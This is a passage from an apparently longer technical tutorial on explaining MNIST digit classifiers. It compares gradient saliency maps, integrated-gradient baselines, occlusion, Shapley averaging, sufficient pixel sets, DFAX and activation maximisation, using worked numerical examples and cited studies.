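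### The black background

Most of an MNIST image is background, with a value of 0. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by that value, so every black pixel gets a score of exactly zero. The gap at the top of a 4 consists of black pixels, so it can't appear in the map, however strongly ink there would affect the network's output. Integrated gradients from a black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of zero, because x_i − x′_i is zero there. The plain signed gradient can be nonzero at black pixels, which is why Baehrens and colleagues could see missing strokes.

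A different baseline makes the gap visible. Suppose that the difference between the logits of 4 and 9 is linear in two pixels, with a weight of +1 for the end of the crossbar, which has full ink, and −1 for the open top, which has none. Integrated gradients then gives

| Baseline | End of the crossbar | Open top |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full ink (1) | 0 | 1 |

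All the credit for a 4 over a 9 goes to the crossbar with the black baseline and to the gap with the full-ink baseline. Every row follows correctly from the formula, because each explains the difference from a different starting image. The grey baseline in the middle row is a questionable compromise, since a grey square is hardly an empty image and the network has never seen one. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including the average of the training images, a blurred copy of the input, and averaging the results from many real training images used as baselines.

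Even a black baseline is not entirely neutral, because the probabilities of the ten digits add up to 1 and can't all be near zero for a blank image. Sundararajan and his co-authors note that one can usually find a baseline with a prediction near zero, so that the map accounts for nearly the whole output. But if a network gives a blank image a 0.6 probability of being a 1, the attributions from integrated gradients for a real 1 can add up to at most 0.4. It helps to run the baseline through the network before reading the map.

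### Two networks that compute the same function

How much depends on the value chosen for "nothing there" became clear in an experiment on MNIST. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on images in the usual encoding, from 0 for black to 1 for full ink. They then built a second network for images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black is −1 and full ink is 0. The second network has the same weights. Only the biases in its first layer differ, by exactly the amount that cancels the shift:

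new bias = old bias − w · m, where m is the shift, here −1 for every pixel

Every hidden unit therefore has the same activity in both networks, so both give each digit the same scores and classify 98.3% of digits correctly. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable explanation should also be the same for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

| Method | Maps from the two networks |
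|---|---|
| Gradient | Identical |
| Gradient times input | Different |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Different |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of the darkest pixel value | Identical |
| SmoothGrad | As for the method it averages |

The gradient passes because a shift doesn't change slopes. Gradient times input fails, as the two pixels of the 4 show. In the first network, the crossbar pixel is 1 and the gap pixel is 0, so multiplying them by their gradients, 1 and −1, gives 1 and 0. In the second network, the pixels are 0 and −1, so the products are 0 and 1, and the credit moves from the ink to the gap. These are the first and last rows of the baseline table, because multiplying by the input compares it with an image of zeros, which in the second network is a page covered in ink.

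Integrated gradients behaves the same way if its baseline is all zeros. If the user instead defines the baseline as the darkest value in the data, it becomes −1 in the second network. The difference between image and baseline then doesn't change, so the map doesn't either.

That definition fails for more complex shifts. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint chequerboard to all the images and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. The chequerboard then appeared in the maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with either baseline. They also calculated a shift that would produce a picture of their choice. For one digit, they found each pixel's shift by dividing its desired map value by the gradient, then subtracting the pixel's original value. Multiplying the shifted pixel by the gradient then gives the desired map value. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction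 to keep the digit visible, and a hand-drawn cat appeared in the digit's map.

One can object that these baselines no longer mean what they did. In the chequerboard network, a chequerboard represents blank paper, and using it as the baseline restores the original map. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists the general result among the method's formal properties, which is that attributions do not change if the input, baseline and model all shift together. On this view, the experiment exposes a careless choice of baseline more than a fault in integrated gradients. Gradient times input cannot be defended this way, because its baseline is fixed at zero. The careless choice is easy to make because many programs subtract the average pixel value before training, after which zero represents a shade of grey. A user who leaves the software's baseline at zero then unintentionally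 compares the input with a grey page.

### Why the maps are noisy

Gradient maps of ordinary digit networks tend to look speckled, with positive and negative pixels side by side where a person would see a single stroke. The ReLU is part of the reason. For any fixed set of active units, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. When a change in the image switches a unit on or off, the gradient jumps to a new value. The score doesn't jump, because a unit switches exactly when its activity is zero.

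Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x₁, x₂), which a pooling block also computes. When x₁ is slightly larger, the gradient is (1, 0), and when x₂ is slightly larger, it is (0, 1). An imperceptible change in the input can therefore move all the importance from one pixel to the other while barely changing the output, and a digit network contains thousands of places where the gradient can switch like this.

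To see the effect on a real classifier, they moved a handwritten 2 from left to right across the input of an MNIST network and computed maps for the digit 2 at each position. They added up the relevance in each quarter of the image and plotted the four totals alongside the score. The totals should change somewhat as the ink moves from the left half to the right half, but those for squared gradients and for gradient times input jumped up and down while the score stayed fairly steady. Adding up the relevance over a quarter of the image should have averaged out much of the speckle, so the instability isn't confined to single pixels.

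Only deep Taylor decomposition, a method that passes the score back layer by layer in proportion to each unit's contribution, changed reasonably smoothly. Montavon and his co-authors had developed that method. Smoothness is also limited evidence of quality, since a method that returned the same grey square for every image would pass this test perfectly. The jumps may also accurately reflect a network whose gradient changes that abruptly. In that case the gradient at a single image is correct, but it is a poor guide to how the network treats a digit moved by one pixel.

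Another source of noise is weights that training barely changes. Backpropagation changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value of the pixel it connects to. The corner pixels are 0 in practically every MNIST image, so in a network with connections from every pixel, like the one Kindermans and colleagues used, their weights stay close to their random starting values (unless the training procedure also shrinks unused weights). The gradient at those pixels correctly shows that ink in the corner would change the score, but it reflects the random starting weights. Gradient times input hides this noise because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, which is 0.

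SmoothGrad removes the part of the noise that varies between the noisy copies. It can't remove a random pattern that all the copies share, and it adds some noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that many of the noisy pixel values lie outside the valid range, where the network wasn't trained, and puts the resulting share of noise at about 12.6%. MNIST should be an unfavourable case, because most pixels are exactly at the lower limit and half of the values sampled for them will be negative.

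A smoother map is more pleasant to look at, but that is only weak evidence that it is right. Bau notes that maps from some gradient-based methods hardly change when one scrambles weights in the network. He also suspects that speckled maps are falsely precise, because it is hard to believe that the network does not use a pixel shown as dark when it lies between two bright ones on the same stroke.

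### Cleaner gradients from robust training

The noise is related to another weakness of neural networks, their vulnerability to adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network misclassifies them. One way to make them is to use the gradient to shift every pixel a little in the direction that raises the training penalty. If hundreds of pixels have small rates that look like noise, these shifts can add up to a large change in the score.

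Adversarial training uses such examples to make a network more resistant to them. For each batch of images, it searches for the small changes that raise the penalty most, then adjusts the weights to lower the penalty on the altered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained MNIST networks this way under one of two limits on the changes. The first let every pixel change by up to 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. The second capped the square root of the sum of squared changes at 1.5, enough to alter nine pixels by half the scale.

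Tsipras and colleagues then drew the unsmoothed gradient of the penalty for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The ordinary networks' maps looked like noise. The adversarially trained networks' maps followed features that people notice, such as the edges of strokes. The evidence is a set of example pictures, for digits and for two sets of photographs, and they call these experiments "only exploratory".

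Their explanation is that robust networks rely on different evidence. For example, a task might have one strong feature, which agrees with the right answer 95% of the time, and 900 weak ones, each shifted by 0.1 towards the right answer but with random variation of standard deviation 1. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 1/30, so its shift of 0.1 is three standard deviations and it gives over 99% accuracy. An ordinary linear classifier will use this average, and its map will show 900 small weights. But an adversary who can change each feature by 0.2 can turn every shift of 0.1 into −0.1, which reduces accuracy to below 1%. A classifier trained against this adversary has to rely on the strong feature instead. Its accuracy is 95% with or without the attack, and its map has a single bright spot.

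Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the answer, whereas adversarial training gave those pixels none. With the full training set, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered test images as the permitted changes to the training images grew, but with few training images it could improve that accuracy, especially on MNIST.

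Etmann and colleagues replaced the pictures with a measurement. They trained 16 MNIST networks, adding to the penalty a term for the squared length of its own gradient, and varied the strength of that term from 10 to 180,000. This makes a network robust without adversarial examples. Robustness here is the distance from an image to the nearest one that the network classifies differently. Where the network is roughly linear, that distance is the gap between two logits divided by the length of the gap's gradient, taking the rival digit for which the result is smallest. A gap of 3 with a gradient of length 2 puts the boundary 1.5 away. They compared this with the alignment between the image x and the gradient g of the winning logit:

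alignment = |x · g| / ‖g‖

The numerator of the alignment is the absolute value of the sum of gradient times input over all pixels. For a linear classifier with two classes and no bias, alignment equals robustness, so a more robust classifier of this kind must have a map that looks more like its input. In the MNIST networks, median alignment also rose with median robustness, but levelled off at a robustness of about 2.4. Up to about that point, gradient times input accounted for nearly all of the typical gap between the logits. Its share then soon fell below half, with biases making up the rest. Within a single MNIST network, digits further from the boundary also had better-aligned maps. For photographs, the relation was visible only between networks.

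Alignment measures resemblance to the digit, so a map that copied the image would score highest. As Etmann and colleagues point out, black pixels add nothing to the numerator, even if the network uses the absence of a stroke there. A robust network whose gradient marked the gap in a 4 would have lower alignment, because the marked pixels increase the length of g. The measurements therefore confirm that robust networks have more digit-like gradients on average, but they don't establish whether those gradients more accurately reflect what the network uses.

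*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that gradients look right to people in networks of intermediate robustness. In its experiments with small photographs, excessive robustness reduced both accuracy and the gradients' alignment with human perception. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) describes a defence for digit classifiers that resists small changes to every pixel but remains highly vulnerable to changes measured in other ways. The defended network also confidently classifies unrecognisable images, and the changes that fool it make little sense to people. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, found that when they allowed large changes, the altered images for robust networks often looked like members of another class. The two results may differ because they involve different defences and sizes of change, but they make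 it risky to infer from a network's resistance to one kind of attack that it relies on sensible evidence.

Adding random noise to the training images is a milder treatment that can also help. Smilkov and colleagues found that it sharpened the maps on MNIST, and that averaging the maps over noisy copies of the input image sharpened them further. But any such training produces a different network. If a post office wants to know why its current digit reader took a 4 for a 9, a clean map from a robustly retrained copy describes the copy, which may have read the digit correctly, and for different reasons.

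## Occlusion and what happens when part of the digit is hidden

A gradient describes how the score responds to tiny changes in the pixels, so it can be a poor guide to the effect of erasing a whole stroke. Occlusion erases the stroke and measures how the score changes.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a photograph classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across each photograph, ran the classifier at every position and mapped the probability of the correct class. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, that probability dropped when the square covered the dog's face. They also mapped the most probable class at each position, which was "tennis ball" when the square covered the face but left a ball visible. For a digit, the second kind of map would show where a patch makes the network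 misclassify a 4, and as which digit.

### Sliding a patch over the digit

The usual score for a patch is the score of the whole image minus the score with the patch replaced:

R_i = f(x) − f(x with patch i replaced)

Zeiler and Fergus plotted only the second term, so low values mark the important places in their maps. With the subtraction, R_i is positive if the patch's content raised the score and negative if it lowered it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, writes the altered image as x ⊙ (1 − m_i). The mask m_i is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so this version sets every hidden pixel to 0. If the question is why the network predicted 4 rather than 9, f should be the difference between their logits, for the reasons given earlier.

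A 28 by 28 image fits seven 4 by 4 pixel patches across and seven down, so moving the patch 4 pixels at a time takes 49 forward passes and gives a 7 by 7 map. Moving it 1 pixel at a time gives 25 positions in each direction, or 625 passes. Most pixels then lie under the patch at 16 different positions, and a program can average the 16 scores to get a value for the pixel. Both methods need one more pass for the unaltered image.

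A gradient needs one forward and one backward pass, whatever the size of the image, while occlusion needs many runs. The difference hardly matters for a small digit network, but it does for photographs. Bau lists the hundreds of runs per image among occlusion's main disadvantages, along with the arbitrary choice of what shape to hide and how to hide it.

The size of the patch also affects the map. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) tested grey squares of several sizes on a photograph, and only the bigger squares gave a map that concentrated on the main subject. On a digit, covering one pixel of a stroke slightly reduces the response of the filters around it, and max pooling may hide even that change because it keeps only the largest number in each block. A 4 by 4 patch can cut the stroke. A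 14 by 14 patch hides a quarter of the image and may change the score a great deal, but it cannot show which of several strokes was responsible.

Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) point out in *Believe The HiPe* that nobody can know the best patch size in advance, so users end up repeating the scan with different sizes. Their method starts with large, overlapping patches, then uses smaller ones only in the most influential regions. On photographs it was more than 20 times faster than existing methods that treat the classifier as a black box. However, a large patch may contain one stroke that favours a digit and another that counts against it, and if their effects cancel, the method doesn't examine that region with smaller patches. It also discards negative scores. The full scan of a digit takes only 625 runs, so there is little reason to accept either limitation.

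### What to put in the hole

The network needs a value for every pixel and has no way to represent a patch as unknown, so occluding a patch means replacing its pixels with other values. On MNIST, every simple choice of replacement has an obvious flaw.

Because the background is black, filling a stroke with black erases it, but filling an empty region with black leaves the image unchanged and gives a score of exactly zero. The map can therefore never highlight the open top of a 4, as with gradient times input.

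By contrast, a full-ink fill leaves most of a stroke's ink in place, so covering a stroke has little effect. Placing the fill over the open top of the 4 closes the loop and may produce a 9, and placing it over an empty corner adds a solid block that no writer would have made. A grey fill adds a fainter block. Zeiler and Fergus could use grey more safely because they worked with photographs, where a grey area is less unusual.

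The fill used in occlusion corresponds to the baseline in integrated gradients. In the previous section's linear example, hiding either pixel with black, mid-grey or full ink gives it the same score as the matching baseline.

Even a black patch can add an artificial edge when it covers ink. The earlier filter, with −1 in its left column and +1 in its right, returns 0 over solid ink. If a black patch removes the left part of a thick stroke, the filter returns 3 at the patch's right-hand border, where there is now a vertical edge. The change in the final score then combines the effect of losing ink with the response to the new edge. More generally, a digit with a square missing is an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, and training did not determine how the network should respond to it.

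One remedy is to fill the hole with something plausible. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods differ only in how they remove features, which output they follow and how they summarise the results. For the removal, they argue that one choice alone agrees with the rules of probability, which is to average the output over everything that the hidden pixels could have been, given the visible ones:

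F(x_S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here S is the set of visible pixels, x_S is their values, and E is the average over images X that have those values in S. Suppose that the difference between the logits of 4 and 9 is 3 for a certain 4 and −2 if something closes its open top. Suppose also that, judging by the rest of the digit, one writer in five would have closed it. Hiding the open top then gives three different results:

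| Fill | Logit difference after filling | Score of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3 | 0 |
| Full ink, closing the loop | −2 | 5 |
| Average over plausible completions | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2 | 1 |

The black fill misses the gap, while the full-ink fill measures the effect of a change that is unlikely for this writer.

Averaging over completions requires a second model to generate them. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, sampled the hidden patch from a model of the surrounding pixels and mapped the evidence for and against a class in photographs and brain scans. Ancona and colleagues report that this method can take hours for a single image. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, also sampled completions from a generative model, but they searched for the region whose replacement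 changed the decision most instead of sliding a square across the image. They report more compact maps with fewer artefacts than earlier methods.

Blurring the patch is an alternative that needs less computation, but a blurred stroke still shows roughly where the ink was. Filling a patch with its own average, as Cooper and colleagues do, also keeps some information about the ink, because the shade of grey depends on how much ink the patch contained.

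If the patch covers the middle of a 1, a good generative model will use the stroke above and below to redraw the missing piece. The score doesn't change, so the map is blank there, although the network may depend heavily on that ink. The map shows the information that a patch adds to the rest of the image. Errors in the generative model also affect the map, and a reader cannot distinguish them from properties of the classifier.

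### Redundant strokes and Shapley averaging

Hiding one patch at a time fails when a digit contains redundant evidence, regardless of what value fills the patch. When both strokes of the two-stroke node are present, hiding either one leaves the output at 1, so each stroke gets a score of 0. Hiding both reduces the output to 0. If the patch covers only one stroke at a time, the map is therefore blank even though the node depends only on these strokes.

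Occlusion can also overstate the strokes' combined contribution. The node ReLU(a + b − 1) fires only if both strokes are present. At (1, 1) its output is 1, and hiding either stroke reduces it to 0, so each stroke gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, which is twice the output.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid both errors by hiding strokes in combination. Start with everything hidden and reveal the strokes one by one in some order, crediting each stroke with the change in output when it appears. Then average over all possible orders. For the two-stroke node there are two orders. If a comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and b adds nothing. If b comes first, it gets the 1 and a gets 0. Each stroke's average is 0.5. With d strokes or patches in all, the general formula is

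φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( F(S with i) − F(S) )

where S runs over every set of patches that does not contain i, |S| is the number of patches in S, and F(S) is the output when only S is visible. The factor in square brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the patches in S come before i. The values always add up to the output for the full image minus the output with everything hidden.

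A third node, (a + b)/2, responds to each stroke separately. At (1, 1), with black as the fill, the three nodes compare as follows:

| Node | Hide a | Hide b | Hide both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either stroke is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Each stroke adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both strokes are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Shapley averaging divides the credit sensibly in every row, but it removes the difference between the rows. The raw results of hiding a, hiding b and hiding both are more useful for finding out whether a stroke is necessary.

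The computation needed rises steeply with the number of pieces. Dividing a digit into 49 patches gives 2⁴⁹ combinations of visible and hidden patches, or about 563 trillion, and treating its 784 pixels separately gives about 10²³⁶. In practice, programs sample random orders in which to reveal the patches. Each order of 49 patches takes 49 runs after the initial one with everything hidden, so 1,000 orders take about 49,000 runs. For the two-stroke node, an estimate from 100 random orders would typically miss the true value of 0.5 by about 0.05. Sampling also exposes the network to many more strange inputs than a sliding patch does, because most of the digit is missing during half of the steps in an order.

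Filling the hidden parts with plausible completions can credit strokes that the network ignores when combined with Shapley averaging, although it seems to be the natural way to avoid such inputs. Suppose a node outputs 1 if stroke a is present and 0 if it is absent, and has no connection to stroke b. If half the digits in the data have both strokes and the other half have neither, seeing b alone makes it certain that a is present. With everything hidden, the average output is 0.5, and revealing either stroke raises it to 1. Both strokes therefore get a Shapley value of 0.25, although the node ignores b. With a black fill, a gets 1 and b gets 0. Hiding one stroke at a time with plausible completions gives 0 for both, even though the node uses a.

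Covert and colleagues recommend plausible completions for finding out what information the features carry about the answer, but say that other ways of removing features may be better for studying how the model calculates its output. For a digit network, the second purpose calls for a fill that doesn't reconstruct the hidden ink, even if some of the resulting images look unnatural.

### Small sets of pixels that are enough

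Instead of dividing credit among all the pixels, Carter and colleagues looked for the small sets mentioned earlier, each of which keeps the probability of the digit at 0.7 or more when every other pixel has its average value. Trying all sets is impossible, so they used a procedure that removes pixels one at a time:

1. Try masking each remaining pixel in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the probability highest.
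2. Repeat until every pixel is masked, recording the order.
3. Starting from the fully masked image, restore pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches 0.7. The restored pixels form a sufficient set.
4. Mask that set for good and search the remaining pixels for another, stopping when they no longer reach 0.7 together.

The first sweep alone takes 784 + 783 + … + 1 = 307,720 runs of the network, nearly 500 times as many as the 625-position scan. It continues after the probability first falls below 0.7 because the probability can rise again as the procedure masks more pixels. Carter and colleagues show a 9 for which stopping at the first drop would have left a large set. The complete sweep found a much smaller one, with a probability of 0.704. Masking any one pixel in a finished set takes the probability below 0.7, but a still smaller set may exist elsewhere in the image, since the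 procedure never reconsiders a pixel it has masked.

This method distinguishes nodes with the same Shapley values. With a black fill and a threshold of 0.7, it returns two sets, {a} and {b}, for the two-stroke node and one set, {a, b}, for the node that needs both strokes. For the node (a + b)/2, it returns {a, b} at a threshold of 0.7 but {a} and {b} separately at 0.5.

On MNIST, the sufficient sets helped to explain particular errors. Carter and colleagues altered a 9 almost imperceptibly so that the network confidently classified it as a 4. The altered image's sets resembled those of ordinary 4s, so the alteration had added the patterns that the network uses to recognise a 4. They also show sets for 5s that the network mistook for a 6 and for a 0.

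They then took the sets from all the test images that the network confidently classified as 4s, grouped them by where the pixels lay, and found eight groups. In one group, the pixels formed parallel slanted lines, a pattern they say never occurs in other digits. Since a few such strokes are enough for the Keras network to classify an image as a 4, they infer that it would readily mistake other handwritten characters with the same strokes for 4s. A network that relied on the whole shape should be less prone to this mistake.

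Filling hidden pixels with their average values affects how these sets should be interpreted. The average MNIST image is a grey blur, brightest near the middle, so a black pixel kept in the middle of a 0 carries information, and a sufficient set can include gaps as well as ink. But a few sharp pixels on this blur look unlike any real digit, so the probability of 0.7 may not reflect how the network uses the same pixels in a complete digit.

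### When occlusion and gradients agree

For a linear node, hiding a pixel with black gives exactly gradient times input, so occlusion and gradient agree up to a factor of the pixel value. If the node isn't linear, Ancona and colleagues show that one-pixel occlusion still equals the pixel value times an average gradient:

f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0) = x_i × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x with x_i replaced by αx_i) dα

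Here pixel i fades in alone while all the others keep their final values. In integrated gradients, all the pixels fade in together. The two-stroke node shows the consequences, with blank paper as the fill and the baseline:

| Strokes (a, b) | Gradient times input | Hide one stroke | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4 |
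| (0.6, 0.5) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

While the node responds linearly, all four methods give the same result. Just past saturation, occlusion still measures most of the effect that the gradient misses, because it removes enough ink to bring the node back into its linear range. At (1, 1), removing one stroke is no longer enough to bring the node back into that range.

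Ancona and colleagues found a similar pattern in an MNIST network whose hidden units use a smooth, S-shaped function instead of a ReLU. For an image of a 0, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and one-pixel occlusion did not. To compare the maps, they set pixels to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring in each map. The pixels from the occlusion map changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels those from the integrated gradients map had the larger effect. They attribute this to redundancy among the empty pixels in the middle, which matter little individually but much more together.

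The result also implies that the background pixels in this network had a value other than zero, because integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives no credit to a pixel whose value is zero. Setting the middle pixels to zero therefore added something to the image rather than removing anything, presumably by filling the hole in the 0 with grey.

They then tested the idea more widely, on fully connected and convolutional MNIST networks with four kinds of hidden unit. For each image they drew 100 random sets of n pixels, set each set to zero, and checked how well the sum of the pixels' scores predicted the change in the output. When n is 1, one-pixel occlusion matches the change exactly, because its scores are defined as that change, but its predictions got steadily worse as n grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better for large sets. In one fully connected network, gradient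 times input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient methods did, which suggests that the gradient at the image was close to its average as each pixel rose from zero to its value in the image.

No method was perfect for every n. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they tested can be perfect unless the network behaves linearly, because a single number per pixel cannot describe how pixels act in combination. However, they removed random sets of scattered pixels, which is quite different from removing a stroke, so their results don't directly show which map best predicts the effect of erasing the crossbar of a 4.

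### Maps of empty regions from the data alone

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, avoid the question of what to put in the hole by hiding nothing. Their method, DFAX, compares each pixel of the image with the same pixel in a large set of real images that the network has already labelled. If the network classifies the image as a 0, the score of pixel i is

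I_i = (density of the value x_i among images labelled 0) − (density of x_i among all other images)

The density measures how common values close to x_i are. In a simplified example, each pixel is either blank or inked, and the middle pixel is blank in 95% of the images labelled 0 and in 30% of the others. A blank middle pixel then scores 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. A corner pixel that is blank in every image scores 1 − 1 = 0.

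Unlike occlusion with a black fill, DFAX can therefore mark meaningful empty regions. Li and Ting display the 100 highest-scoring pixels for a few digits, which include such sensible regions as the hollow centre of a 0, the space beside a 1 and the area to the left of a 3.

They also tested the maps on an MNIST network with 99% accuracy. They replaced pixels with random noise in order of importance and averaged the probability of the predicted digit as they went. A lower score is better, since it means the most important pixels came first. DFAX scored about 0.16, compared with 0.46 for the best rival and 0.64 for a random order. When they restored pixels instead, so that higher was better, DFAX scored 0.93, the same rival 0.71 and a random order 0.65. The network's output therefore depended on the pixels that DFAX selected, at least when noise replaced them.

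The comparison has some weaknesses. Li and Ting chose DFAX's settings to maximise these same two scores on a separate set of images, though they did the same for any rival method that had settings to tune. They did not compare DFAX with sliding-patch occlusion or any gradient method. The noise also makes the test images unlike real digits, which Li and Ting object to in other methods. They reply that their objection applies to how explanations are built, not how they are tested. The version of Shapley averaging they tested did worse than a random order when pixels were restored, but this may be because it fills hidden pixels with values from real images, while the test fills them with noise.

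A more serious objection is that the formula uses the network only for its labels. Two networks that label every image in the data alike therefore get identical DFAX maps, whatever evidence each uses. The two MNIST networks that Carter and colleagues compared label images almost alike but rely on different pixels, and DFAX would give them nearly the same maps. The maps for a 99% accurate network would also hardly change if they were computed from the correct labels, without the network. Li and Ting present this independence as an advantage, since the method needs no further access to the classifier and can also describe the classes in the data. A bright centre in the map of a 0 is good evidence that blank centres are typical of 0s, but finding out whether a particular network uses the blank centre still requires putting ink there and running the network.

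## Activation maximisation and the image an output node responds to most

Unlike saliency maps and occlusion, activation maximisation needs no handwritten digit, only the network. It looks for the image x with the highest value of

f(x) − λ‖x‖²

where f is the score of the chosen node (usually its logit, for the reasons given earlier) and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. The number λ sets how heavily ink counts against an image. Without this penalty, or some limit on the pixels, a logit may have no highest value, because it can keep growing as the pixel values grow.

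### The search step by step

1. Choose a start image, such as a black page, random grey noise or the average training image.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards to get the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. The weights stay frozen.
3. Move every pixel a small step along its rate, minus the pull of the penalty: x ← x + η(∇f(x) − 2λx), where η is the step size.
4. Clip the pixels, so that negative values become 0 and values above 1 become 1.
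5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the score barely rises, or for a fixed number of rounds. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000.

The gradient in the first round is the saliency map of the start image. Each later round computes a new map for the current image and takes a step along it. Rearranging step 3 shows that the penalty multiplies the image by 1 − 2ηλ before the gradient is added. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, every pixel value shrinks by 1% per round unless the gradient offsets the loss, which is why many programs implement the penalty by shrinking all pixel values by a fixed percentage each round.

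The search stops where no small step helps. A better image may exist elsewhere, so the start image can affect the result.

### Prototypes worked out by hand

For a linear node with weights w and bias b, the search maximises w · x + b − λ‖x‖². Setting the rate of change for each pixel to zero gives w_i − 2λx_i = 0, so the prototype is

x = w / (2λ)

This is the picture of the weights again, at a strength set by λ. When λ = 1, three pixels with weights of 1.2, 0.3 and −0.6 get the values 0.6, 0.15 and −0.3. Clipping changes the last value to 0, so a black pixel in the prototype can have a zero or negative weight. With η = 0.1, each round moves every pixel a fifth of the remaining distance to its final value, and after 20 rounds the image is within about 1% of its final values. If ηλ is greater than 1, the unclipped search overshoots by more each round.

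The output of the two-stroke node, f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 as soon as a + b = 1. More ink only adds to the penalty, so for any λ between 0 and 1 the prototype is the point on the line a + b = 1 where a² + b² is smallest, which is (0.5, 0.5). At λ = 0.2 its value after the penalty is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 for one full stroke. If λ is above 1, both strokes in the prototype drop to 1/(2λ) and the node's output is below 1.

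This prototype correctly shows that the node responds to both strokes, but it doesn't show that either one is enough. The node (a + b)/2 has the same prototype at λ = 0.5, although a single stroke gives it only half the output that both strokes give. The prototype is also an unusual-looking digit, since no writer draws two strokes at half strength.

Without the penalty, the result depends on the start image. From noise of (0.1, 0.6), both strokes grow by 0.15 and the search stops at (0.25, 0.75). From (0.9, 0.3), the search never moves because the gradient is already zero. The node ReLU(a + b − 1), which responds only when both strokes are present, has a zero gradient on a blank image. A search that starts there returns the blank image with an output of 0, even though (1, 1) would give 1, so an empty prototype can be the result of a failed search.

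### The first prototypes from MNIST

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and tried it on networks trained on 2.5 million distorted copies of MNIST digits. The networks had three layers of hidden units and learned without labels, so they were not classifiers. Some were stacked denoising autoencoders, which learned to restore digits from copies with random pixel noise. Others were deep belief networks, which were stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, models that learn how probable an image is. Erhan and colleagues searched for the images that most strongly activated hidden units in the second and third layers, not output nodes.

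They rescaled the image after each step so that its length, ‖x‖, matched that of an average digit, instead of using a penalty. For a linear unit, this also gives the weight picture. They maximised the sum entering each unit's S-shaped function rather than the function's output, which avoided saturation.

Erhan and colleagues ran nine searches per unit, each starting from different random noise. Most searches for the same unit led to roughly the same pattern and similar maximum values. This surprised them, because the response of a third-layer unit is a complicated function that could easily have had many separate peaks. They also tested each pattern on the other units, and the unit it was made for usually responded most strongly.

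Some of the third-layer patterns looked like "pseudo-digits", and many others looked more like parts of digits. The deep belief network can also generate images while one unit is held on. The average of those images looked like one digit or two superimposed digits, whereas activation maximisation gave sharper patterns. Erhan and colleagues thought the patterns resembling parts of digits might represent the single unit more accurately, since generated images also depend on all the other units.

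A digit classifier may not behave quite the same way, for two reasons. The pixel values in these prototypes could fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and forcing them to stay inside it gave worse results, so the images look more like pictures of weights than of ink. Different starting points also stopped producing matching images when Erhan and colleagues moved from photograph patches of 12 by 12 pixels to patches of 20 by 20. They suspected that the images had matched on MNIST because digits are simple data. They report similar observations for networks later trained on labels, but only in one sentence.

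### Why the best "3" may not look like a 3

A classifier's training digits occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, but the network returns ten logits for any image. Training did not penalise a high logit for the digit 3 on images outside the training set. Activation maximisation changes an image to raise that logit, and it soon produces images unlike the training digits.

In an unrestricted search, scattered pixel changes often raise the logit more than strokes do. If the gradient at a grey start image has an average size of 0.05 per pixel and stays constant, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3, each in the direction that raises the logit, adds about 12. Drawing a clean stroke of 40 pixels, each with a gradient of 0.1, adds at most 4. Zhu and Cangelosi observe that the gradients of image networks often have large components in very fine detail, which also makes adversarial examples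 possible, so an unrestricted search fills the image with noise. In a fully connected digit network, the nearly random weights of the corner pixels also produce speckle.

A classifier can also identify a 3 using only the features that separate 3s from the other nine digits, without representing the whole digit. The search can therefore add many of these features to the image without arranging them as a writer would.

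### Fooling images

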